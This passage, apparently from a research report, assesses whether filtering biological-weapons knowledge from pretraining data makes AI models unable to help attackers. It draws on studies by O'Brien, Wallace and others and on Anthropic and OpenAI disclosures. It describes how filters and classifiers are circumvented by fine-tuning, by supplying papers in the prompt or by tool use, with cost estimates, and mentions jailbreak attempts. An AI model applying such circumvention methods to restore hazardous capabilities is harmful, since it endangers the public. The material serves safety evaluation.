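O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when users supply the missing knowledge themselves. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers related to biological threats. Filtered models scored close to chance from memory, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly notes that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online retrieval.

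The open-book test is easier than real research. Every prompt contained the right passage and nothing misleading, and the researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer using the abstract. The result mainly shows that filtering leaves reading comprehension intact.

O'Brien and colleagues also raise an objection to their own result. An attacker who can give the model a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for a small model that looks up a single fact, but much less so for a frontier model, which can work out which of several hundred papers matter, reconcile their methods and adapt them to the equipment available. Most people with a search engine can't do that, and hazard filters are designed to leave these general abilities intact.

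### Fine-tuning the filtered model

Someone with access to a model's parameters can put the missing knowledge back by training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on papers about the hazardous subject for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. These papers came from the collection used to write the benchmark's questions, so the attack was well matched to the test. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one at the end.

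The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes a hazardous subject. A small amount of fine-tuning restored the original scores of an unfiltered model with circuit breaking. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues call this "tamper-resistance" rather than robustness because they expect that enough good data would defeat the filter.

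The attack was also cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing time, and conclude that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That slightly overstates the case, because the filtered models hadn't fully caught up when the run ended, but the remaining cost is unlikely to stop anyone. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more for little extra money.

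The *DETER* results look far worse for filtering. Its largest filtered model was restored with 100,000 tokens, but roughly 3,000 times as many failed to restore O'Brien and colleagues' models. The models and filters differed, but much of the discrepancy probably comes from how each team defined recovery. Glarou and Jaggi considered a model recovered when it matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions.

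Another comparison in *DETER* supports this explanation. At about a billion parameters, the model with suppression needed nine times as many tokens as the one with token filtering to recover its loss on medical papers. But after fine-tuning continued well past that point, the two models had about the same loss on medical questions. A safety case that claims resistance to fine-tuning therefore has to specify what the attacker is trying to recover, and neither study tested anything close to a practical task.

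Fine-tuning may also reveal knowledge the model already had. Scale, which provides data and evaluations for AI developers, worked with several universities and safety organisations to study filtered models of biological sequences. They found that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers, where fine-tuning or a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity can recover it. A low score on the model's ordinary output doesn't rule out such hidden knowledge.

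### Turning the model into an agent

Frontier developers train their models further to act as agents, which can search for information, write and run software, check the results and keep working for hours. The filtering experiments provide almost no evidence about models trained this way. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no such training, and EleutherAI notes that they often repeat themselves and don't follow instructions. Rathi and Radford trained some of their models to chat, but those had only 1.8 billion parameters and answered one question at a time.

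This omission matters because an agent that doesn't know a fact can notice the gap, look for the answer and test whether it works. Closed-book exams measure what a model remembers, but a good agent relies less on memory than on these abilities.

### Gaps that a scaling law would not close

A filtered frontier model's loss on virology papers measures how well it predicts those papers from memory. Even if researchers did enough paired runs to predict that loss exactly, they wouldn't know how much a user could gain by supplying documents, fine-tuning the model or connecting it to other software, because the runs involved none of these.

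The same gaps exist in small models. In *DETER*, fine-tuning restored the loss on medical papers at every size from 113 million to about a billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues found much the same in protein models. The open-book result comes from models of a single size, but it does not depend on their being small. Measuring more precisely how loss changes with size would not solve any of these problems.

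Of the gaps between test scores and the ability to cause harm, the one created by tool use is the most likely to widen as models grow. A filter limits what a model knows from memory, but greater size and better training improve its ability to find and use information it doesn't know. A 7-billion-parameter model and a frontier model could both score 25% on a closed-book virology test, yet the frontier model could be far more useful to someone with a folder of papers. The evidence for this is indirect, since O'Brien and colleagues didn't repeat their open-book test with larger models.

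It is less clear how fine-tuning attacks change with model size. Larger models take more compute to fine-tune, but the amount starts very low. Repeating the 305-million-token attack on a model with 500 billion parameters would take about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, that is about $1,300. Splitting such a large model across many chips would add some expense and difficulty, but the compute required won't by itself protect a filtered model with public parameters, whatever its size.

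Using medicine as an easier stand-in for hazardous subjects should be less of a problem with larger models, which are capable enough for researchers to test those subjects directly.

### What a filter still denies an attacker

A filter can be useful without stopping every attacker. An unfiltered model without other safeguards can supply hazardous knowledge to anyone who asks. With a filtered model, an attacker has to find the right documents and recognise that they are right, or collect a training set and fine-tune the model. Many would-be attackers may be unable to do either.

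O'Brien and colleagues expect good data, rather than compute, to be the main obstacle to fine-tuning. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly hazardous collection might require rarer expertise. The $200,000 figure probably overstates an attacker's costs, since it includes writing the test questions and covers subjects besides biology. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the effectiveness of fine-tuning on it.

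Filtering is also hard to undo by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' hazard scores didn't change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Companies often fine-tune public models on their own harmless data, so this is an advantage.

Filtering and circuit breaking also complement each other. Filtering holds up better against fine-tuning, while circuit breaking stopped the models from using hazardous abstracts in the prompt. But no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

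Combining filtering with circuit breaking is therefore much more useful when the developer keeps the parameters private and controls any fine-tuning. Users then can't easily remove the circuit breaking, and the developer can monitor what they ask. The filtered model's ability to learn from documents becomes an advantage, because the developer can give only vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers.

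This evidence supports the claim that filtering makes misuse harder. But an inability claim has to hold even when users try hard, and here it depends on users having neither the relevant documents nor the means to fine-tune the model. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that users without either will get little hazardous knowledge from the model's memory. A developer could reasonably defend that claim with closed-book tests, provided that the rest of the safety case covers users who have the documents or can fine-tune the model.

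## What developers report from filtering larger models

Companies that train frontier models have also tried hazard filters but have published far less about them than small-model researchers have. The public record consists mainly of one blog post with test scores, an employee's summary of internal work, and short passages in the documents that accompany new models. It gives a rough idea of what effect the companies found, and is more informative about whether they relied on that effect when deciding to release a model.

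### A 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues summarise their experiment at Anthropic as a 33% reduction in harmful capability. They tested a pair of models on multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where guessing earns 25%, and calculated how much of the score above chance survived the filter:

relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

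The filter removed one-third of the model's advantage over guessing, lowering its score by 2.9 percentage points. If each model either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in a hundred and the filtered one about 8.

The fall is almost certainly real, since both scores have a margin of only 0.4 points, but its size is less certain. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 44%. Chen and colleagues also tried a range of cut-offs, and the 33% comes from one of them. If they chose that cut-off partly because it did well on this test, 33% slightly overstates the reduction.

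A frontier model would start from a much higher score, and the experiment doesn't show how much the same filter would lower it. The filter might again remove a third of the advantage over guessing, or again remove 2.9 points. The table shows the gap between these two predictions.

| Score without the filter | Score if the filter removes a third of the advantage | Score if the filter removes 2.9 points |
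|---|---|---|
| 33.7% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| 70% | 55.0% | 67.1% |
| 85% | 65.0% | 82.1% |

The middle column is probably closer to the truth. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered multiple-choice scores by 7.6 points from 43.0%. That is a much larger drop in points but a similar share of the advantage over chance (42%). The comparison is only weak evidence because the filters and questions were different. Even in the middle column, a model that would have scored 85% still scores 65%, which is far above chance.

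Chen and colleagues report results for only one model size, which they call "medium" without giving a parameter count, so nobody outside Anthropic can place the results on a scaling curve. They found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose or code, but the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret. They left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

### Why Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit

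In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on pretraining filters for chemical and biological weapons. He said the approach is attractive because, if a model doesn't know the subject, the developer has much less to fear from jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) or theft of the model's parameters.

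Wei's main objection was that no filter Anthropic tried was both narrow enough and effective enough. Removing only text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filters gave mixed results, and Wei thought making them work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filters to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. He wrote that Anthropic had tried filtering with this in mind too, but that it did not provide enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, partly because it can update them quickly when someone finds a new attack.

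Wei did not rule out filtering subjects that have little legitimate use, or filtering for other purposes, such as keeping papers on how to control AI systems out of training data.

Wei's account is easy to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' optimistic post from the previous August, although it sounds like a reversal. Chen and colleagues measured how much filtering lowered a score compared with no filter, while Wei was asking how capable the model remained. A drop from 33.7% to 30.8% is a clear effect, but it is of little use to someone who needs the model to be unable to help. Wei may not have had that experiment in mind, but its data could support both statements.

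Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but argued that nobody should change their mind much without more detail. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a multi-stage filter, and how the loss of dangerous knowledge compared with the loss of neighbouring, legitimate knowledge. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks that experts had designed for models with tools, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

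That last doubt applies to some of Wei's claims more than others. He presents the small effect of narrow filters and the mixed results of broad ones as findings. His claim about harm to science is a prediction about filters that Anthropic did not finish developing, and his point about tools is mostly a prediction too. The findings deserve moderate weight even though he gives no numbers, since Anthropic had the data and compute to test filters properly and would have gained from a safeguard that jailbreaks can't defeat. The predictions deserve less weight, because a company that has already invested in classifiers has some reason to stop looking for a better filter.

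O'Brien had two practical replies to the prediction about lost legitimate knowledge. One is that, in his team's experiments, replacing the removed text with extra general biology made up for most of that loss. If Anthropic didn't do this, it may have overestimated the loss.

The other reply was that a developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and release it to the general public, then continue training a copy on the removed text and offer that copy only to registered biologists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post about the GRAM method of Roland and colleagues, calls filtering a "blunt instrument" because each combination of permitted subjects needs its own expensive training run. O'Brien's proposal avoids most of that expense because both versions share the first and largest part of their training. Filters are easy to undo because an attacker can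 restore the missing knowledge with a small fraction of the original compute, and the developer can add it back in the same way.

The point about tools is harder to answer. Once a model can look up hazardous papers, the developer needs a safeguard that stops it from using them to help an attacker. If that safeguard is reliable, it would also stop the model from passing on what it remembers, so the filter adds little. This argument is strong when a company runs the model on its own computers, but much weaker when the model's parameters are public, because users can switch off any external classifier. O'Brien makes this distinction, and his own research was about open models. He and Wei therefore disagree less than it seems, because each is mostly discussing the kind of release he knows best.

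### Claude Opus 4

One participant in an online discussion of Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already filtered CBRN text from Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below the company's threshold, but that the model still did not end up clearly below it. If true, this would be the most relevant case on record, because a frontier developer would have tried and failed to restore an inability claim by filtering.

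Anthropic requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models above the threshold. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 confirms the second half of the claim, that the company could not rule out the model needing those protections.

The first half of the claim remains unconfirmed. In its description of the training data, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including the removal of duplicates and "classification". That term could cover a hazard filter, but it could also cover an ordinary filter for spam or poor writing. Anthropic does not mention a filter for hazardous text in its account of the release decision or in the results of the biological tests.

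Tests on the model itself settled the matter. In the most direct one, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, which is 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable. The result was under that limit, but too close to it for the company to rule out the need for stronger protections. That judgment seems right, given the small groups and the margin of 13 points on each average.

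Claude Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while two earlier Claude models each beat them on 18. Anthropic considers these scores unreliable because people graded them by hand. On long virology tasks that required planning and tool use, Claude Opus 4 did substantially better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. A hazard filter could produce this combination of unchanged knowledge and improved practical skill, but so could ordinary progress in reasoning and tool use without any filter. The scores can't show which explanation is right without a comparison to an otherwise identical model trained without a filter.

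Anthropic failed to show that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, so it argued that it could control the model. Its plan, described in *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), consists of classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, slower monitoring afterwards, vetting of users who need exemptions, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, outside intelligence on attackers, and rapid repairs. The public version of the report is redacted and mentions no pretraining filter. A filter might still exist, but an unmentioned one can't have contributed much to the public argument. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the classifiers "central" to protecting the released model.

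Anthropic had a kind of evidence for its classifiers that no developer has published for a hazard filter at this scale. It invited the public to attack an earlier version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, only four got through all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with different, smaller classifiers, so this evidence also comes from a substitute for the deployed system. But the substitution is modest compared with using models thousands of times smaller to infer what a frontier model doesn't know.

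Anthropic again describes data cleaning and filtering only in general terms for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model. It also lists synthetic data from other models among its sources, which is one way filtered knowledge could return. The company says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025) is a better example of a release in which a filter might matter, because anyone can download the parameters of its two models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed hazardous text, especially on biosecurity, from the pretraining data with the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

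OpenAI tested whether these changes had made the model safe. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it to research biology with a web browser, using expert datasets and laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model.

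The fine-tuned model was a capable biological assistant. It scored above the approximate baseline for human experts on questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from first idea to release, but did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its leading models, to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. It was about equal to o3 on a further set of tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

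OpenAI based its release decision largely on these comparisons. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. Filtering the data may have helped keep the scores down, but neither reason for release depends on knowing whether it did.

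Wallace and colleagues tried to find out whether the changes to the data had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini. The two models had similar scores on general science and mathematics tests, but OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way. The researchers trained both models not to refuse and expected o4-mini to do better on biology. It didn't, and they concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

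*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* goes too far in citing this as a case in which filtering proved ineffective. The only data difference that Wallace and colleagues report between the two models is the amount of ordinary biology text. They don't say whether o4-mini's data had gone through the CBRN filter. If it had, the comparison can't reveal the filter's effect, and if it hadn't, the comparison mixes the filter's effect with that of the biology text. It is also not a paired run, because the models differ in more than their data, and those differences could hide a real effect of several points.

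The small-model results suggest that halving a dataset would have little effect, since filtering had only a weak effect in Roland and colleagues' test when about half of the specialist text got through. The o4-mini comparison confirms that partial removal does very little, but it does not show what a high-recall filter would do to a model of this size.

Wallace and colleagues also draw a more hopeful inference: if having twice as much biology text gave o4-mini no advantage, an attacker might gain little by pretraining gpt-oss further on such text. But the text that matters most to an attacker is what the CBRN filter removed, and they acknowledge that further pretraining on those documents might add more than their reinforcement learning did. Their attack was otherwise very thorough, but they did not test this step, which would have undone the filter most directly and shown how much protection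 it gave.

The experiment provides some evidence for Wei's view of tools. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser, neither of which requires the model to have memorised anything new. A filtered model that reaches o3's level with a browser may have had very little missing from its memory, or it may have looked up what was missing, but the outcome is the same for an inability claim.

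### How well this matches the small-model results

Chen and colleagues ran the only paired comparison with published numbers, and they found an effect in the same direction as the small-model studies did. The effect is also roughly the same size as the one O'Brien and colleagues found, if both are expressed as a share of the advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions. None of the developers' reports contradicts the finding that a well-made filter reduces a model's knowledge.

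Wei's remarks about narrow and broad filters fit the research better than they first seem to. Rathi and Radford removed the whole of medicine, and the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* removed one document in twelve. Both removed far more than text directly about weapons. If broad removal works and narrow removal does not, the small-model researchers and Anthropic may have observed the same thing and differ mainly over whether the loss of legitimate science is acceptable. A company that sells its models to pharmaceutical researchers will judge that loss differently from a non-profit laboratory.

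The extrapolation depends most on the finding that the effect of filtering grows with model size, and developers have published nothing that supports or contradicts it. Checking it in larger models would require published results from paired runs at two or more larger sizes, which none of these reports includes. The trend in Anthropic's post on GRAM is the one that Roland and colleagues measured in small models.

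The comparison is also imprecise because developers leave out relevant details. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that model cards often omit how much data a filter removed and how much compute the filtering used. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reports where the filter came from but not its recall, so readers can't tell whether the filter was weak or was strong and still failed. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes Stella Biderman, the executive director of EleutherAI, who calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributes this to competition and fear of copyright claims. Those motives are unrelated to whether filters work, so the omissions are poor evidence in either direction.

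The developers' decisions are easier to interpret than their data. Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 lacked the hazardous ability, so it controlled access to that ability instead. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data and then based its safety case on how the finished model performed under attack. Neither company publicly argued that a frontier model was safe because hazardous material had been filtered from its training data, although both knew more about their own filters than any outside researcher did.

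Only a larger experiment with open methods is likely to settle the disagreement about scale. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research had wanted to measure scaling laws for filtering but lacked the compute, and that they hoped to begin in 2026, perhaps not until the second half of the year.

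## What evidence from the full-size model would confirm the claim

Five kinds of evidence could fill most of the gaps that small proxy runs leave, and none requires an unfiltered frontier model. The table lists what each would support and what result would count against the claim.

| Test | What it supports | Main cost | Result that would defeat the claim | Done so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests with strong elicitation and tools | The model is below the threshold under realistic use | Expert time | A score above the threshold in any realistic set-up | Yes, by large developers |
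| Fine-tuning on the removed material | The tests can detect the knowledge, and reversing the filter is hard | Thousands of dollars of computing | Dangerous ability after cheap fine-tuning | On models of up to 7 billion parameters |
| A forecast fixed in advance | The filter's effect persists in larger models | A few million dollars for a large paired run | Loss on the forget domain well below the forecast | For ordinary loss, but not for a filter |
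| A leakage audit | The filter worked on this training data | Reading tens of thousands of documents | Enough hazardous text for the model to learn from | No published example from a frontier developer |
| Planted facts | The model can't learn much from what leaked | Little computing, but early planning | Learning from as few exposures as leakage provides | On models of up to 70 billion parameters, but not to assess a hazard filter |

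### Testing the finished model

Capability tests of the filtered model need strong elicitation, and how thorough it must be depends on the attackers the safety case covers. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to give the model tools such as a web browser, run it as an agent and fine-tune it. Evaluators should then keep improving the set-up on practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and no known technique would predictably bring a large gain. Less thorough elicitation may be enough if the safety case covers only unskilled users.

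Evaluators should run each test on the filtered model under at least three conditions: from memory, with a browser, and with a folder of relevant papers. The score from memory shows what the filter kept out of the model. But the inability claim depends on the highest score, because a user can give the model a browser or papers.

Tests in which the model works alone cover attackers who can build an agent. Trials with human participants show how much the model helps people who lack the skill, but they are expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than attackers. In both cases, evaluators can't say which score corresponds to dangerous help unless they know how well comparable people do without the model.

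Some attackers may also have better data or techniques than the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that a moderate improvement after release would still leave the model below the dangerous level. They also recommend that independent reviewers read the records of individual test runs. This would help with a filtered model, because a reviewer can often see whether the model failed because it lacked a fact or because its browser crashed.

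### Fine-tuning as a positive control

A low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the test is poor. Laboratories distinguish these possibilities with a positive control, a sample they know contains the target substance. If the test misses the substance in that sample, the test is faulty. For a filtered model, the positive control is a copy that the developer has fine-tuned on the removed material.

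If the copy scores much higher than the original, the tests can detect the missing knowledge, and the original probably scored low because it lacked that knowledge. If the copy's score stays low, either the fine-tuning failed or the tests are insensitive. The developer can find out which by holding some of the removed papers out of the fine-tuning and measuring the copy's loss on them. If that loss falls sharply while the scores stay the same, the copy has learned something that the tests don't measure, and the original's low score is almost no evidence of inability. If the loss was already low before fine-tuning, the filter probably let some of the material through.

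The same experiment measures how hard the filter is to reverse. The developer can test the copy at intervals and record how much data and computing it took to cross the threshold. This is fairly cheap. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned each protein model on up to 1.3 billion tokens. At the chip price and speed used earlier, fine-tuning a language model with 500 billion parameters on that many tokens would cost about $5,500 in computing. The developer's filter has also already collected the hazardous text, which an outside attacker would find hardest to get. The main difficulty is security, since a successful control is a dangerous model that the developer has to guard and then delete.

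The control should also include text that is related to the test but does not closely match it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model of genetic sequences trained without viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. The fine-tuning data covered related viruses but excluded one species. Within 50 steps (0.72 hours on one H100 chip), the model predicted the excluded species' sequences about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. An attacker may therefore need only part of the removed material, or something similar to it.

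The fine-tuned copy can also partly replace the missing unfiltered version. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest filtered protein model by fine-tuning it, then trained it and the unfiltered model further on the same laboratory measurements. The two models' correlation scores differed by at most 0.001 for viral mutations and 0.005 for non-viral ones. A developer could compare the filtered frontier model with its fine-tuned copy to estimate how much the filter had reduced the model's capability.

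That estimate could be too high, because the copy is trained on the hazardous text in a short period at the end of its training. Ordinary pretraining would have spread the text over months, and models tend to retain recent material better. Fine-tuning also slightly worsens performance on other data. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, restoring viral performance raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026, far less than the viral gap it closed.

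Nobody has published the control experiment of fine-tuning a filtered frontier model on the material its filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on hazardous papers, but Wallace and colleagues' attack on gpt-oss left out the material OpenAI's filter removed.

### A forecast that could turn out wrong

Researchers can fit a smooth curve to almost any results they have already seen. If they write down a forecast before the larger run starts and it proves accurate, luck or selective reporting is a much less likely explanation. The forecast should specify the test text, a predicted range and what result would count as failure.

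Small models have accurately predicted the ordinary loss of a much larger one. *About Delphi* describes how Marin, an open research project, used them to forecast the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10²³ FLOP. Marin registered the forecast in advance, and it was within 0.2% of the true value. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run it predicted. If forecasts for a filter were equally accurate, they would be precise enough for a safety case. With a loss exponent of 0.1, errors of 0.2% in opposite directions for the filtered and unfiltered models would change the estimated compute slowdown by only about 4%.

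Forecasts for a filter will probably be less accurate, since leakage and reconstruction could change how filtered models scale in ways that don't show up in small runs. Lourie and colleagues also cite a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and unreliable when based on small models.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. Suppose unfiltered models follow an exponent of exactly 0.1, while the exponent for filtered models could be off by 0.01 in either direction. Extrapolating from the largest models that Roland and colleagues trained to one of Grok 4's size covers a factor of about 170,000 in compute, so the estimated slowdown could be off by a factor of 3.3. Starting from a paired run at 10²⁴ FLOP would reduce the compute factor to 500 and the possible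 error in the slowdown to a factor of 1.9. That is a substantial improvement for a few million dollars, and the paired run would also provide a better estimate of the exponent.

The forecast should cover test scores as well as loss, though researchers disagree about how far scores can be predicted. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) forecast how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve a set of problems, and found that only models within about a factor of 100 of its compute gave useful forecasts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, finding that a simple power law linked training compute directly to accuracy on several popular tests, provided that all the models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Neither paper studied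 a subject that had been filtered out of the training data, so a developer would first have to test the method on its own filtered models.

After the paired run, the developer can check the forecast on checkpoints, which are copies of the frontier model saved during training. There is no unfiltered twin to compare against at this stage, so one useful measure is the gap between the filtered model's own loss on the forget domain and its loss on the retain domain. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) used 255 models to study how performance gaps between different kinds of test text change with scale. Researchers could fit the same kind of curve to results from small filtered models and extend it to the frontier run.

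Evaluating checkpoints during training gives a developer early warning that a filter is failing. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* finds that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that without such checks, a developer might not discover that its filter had failed until the end of training, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch. A warning a third of the way through is still late, because the model has already trained on a third of the leaked text, but it leaves time to improve the filter or prepare other safeguards.

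### Auditing the filtered data for leakage

A developer can check the filter's work by drawing a random sample of the documents it let through and having experts read them. If a fraction p of those documents is hazardous, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

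If experts read 10,000 of the filtered documents and find nothing hazardous, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the filtered documents are hazardous. This limit is 3 divided by the number of documents read, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

The frontier model in the earlier leakage example was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 36 billion documents of about 1,000 tokens each. At that scale, an upper limit of 0.03% still allows nearly 11 million hazardous documents. The filter in that example missed 5% of the hazardous text, which left 1.8 million hazardous documents, or one in 20,000. A sample of 10,000 documents would contain none of them about 61% of the time.

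To reduce that chance to 5%, the experts would have to read 60,000 documents. At a minute each, this would take 1,000 hours, which a frontier developer could afford. Showing that at most 1,000 documents leaked through in the whole corpus would require a clean sample of 108 million, or 1.8 million hours of reading. Random sampling can therefore expose a poor filter, but experts can't realistically read enough to show that a good one is nearly perfect.

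Reviewers also miss some hazardous documents. If they recognise only 80% of them, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The developer can measure this rate by secretly adding known hazardous documents to the sample as a positive control. This check matters more if the reviewer is a language model, because it may miss the same kinds of documents as the filter.

Sampling more heavily from suspicious documents would find leaks faster, but the developer should also sample the rest. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, the classifier never read the nearly 92% of documents that passed the keyword check. In a corpus of 36 billion documents, that group would contain 33 billion. Even if a sample of 10,000 from it turned up no hazardous documents, the group could still contain almost 10 million. The audit should also include the text that the developer adds late in training, which often contains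 more scientific papers.

A developer could also search the pretraining corpus for sentences from the most dangerous papers. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes an index that can count every exact copy of a sentence in such a corpus in about thirty milliseconds. The count is only a minimum, because a different punctuation mark or line break is enough to hide a copy, and searches for whole paragraphs usually find nothing. A faulty search also returns zero, so the developer should first search for a sentence that is definitely in the corpus.

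### Planting harmless facts

The developer needs to know how many documents it takes for the model to learn a fact in order to interpret the number of leaked documents. It can test this by inventing harmless facts, inserting them into the training data at known frequencies and checking which ones the model learns. The facts have to be fictional so that the model can't learn them from other documents.

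In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used this method on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned passages, invented biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training corpus. The material that never appeared gave a baseline for how well the models could guess. They found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies has less effect in a larger one. A frontier model's larger corpus would therefore reduce memorisation of leaked documents if their number stayed fixed, but that number normally grows with the corpus.

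Larger models also need fewer copies of a passage to reproduce it. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) planted passages from old books and measured how closely models reproduced them, on a scale from 0 to 1 where unrelated text scores about 0.18. After 64 exposures, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.52 and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.89. After eight exposures, both still scored close to 0.18. Counting how often facts already occur in the data would be easier than planting new ones, but it can't establish cause. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its comparison of how often models saw terms and how they represented facts.

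Planting does little harm to the model if the developer is careful. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments inside one training run, together changing 1.8% of the data. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 55.15% on general test questions, against 55.51% for a model trained without them. They also found a way to check whether experiments interfere with one another that takes little compute. They briefly trained a partly finished model on each experiment's data, looked for changes in the results of the others, and found none that mattered.

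At least one team has done this in a much larger model. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes planting passages up to 128 times in the training data of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models couldn't recall the passages, but the team had used a training method designed to prevent memorisation, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary training.

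Combining planted facts with the leakage audit would make both more useful. Suppose the 1.8 million leaked documents in the earlier example cover 100,000 hazardous facts evenly, with one fact per document. The model would then see each fact 18 times. If it learned most planted facts from 16 exposures, the filter would have failed. If it needed 200, it probably wouldn't learn the average leaked fact, though some facts would appear far more often than average because filters tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly.

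The test has to detect learning that recitation doesn't reveal. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, burying passages 4,000 tokens into a training sequence almost completely prevented models from reciting them, but the larger model still became much better at predicting the passages with more exposures. A developer who tested only recitation would have missed this learning. Invented facts planted for the test may also be harder to learn than real hazardous ones, because a model can't work them out from other things it knows. A cautious developer would therefore assume that real facts need fewer exposures than invented ones.

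A variation on this method could test the filter itself at full size. The developer would choose perhaps 200 obscure, harmless subjects, such as individual species of beetle, build a filter for each the same way it built its hazard filter, and apply a randomly chosen half of them. Comparing the finished model's scores on the filtered and unfiltered subjects would show the effect of filtering at frontier size without a second model. This is only a proposal, and beetles are easier to separate from the rest of biology than dangerous virology is. But it would be the closest a developer could get to a frontier-scale paired run at almost no extra cost.

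### Below the threshold, or below it because of the filter

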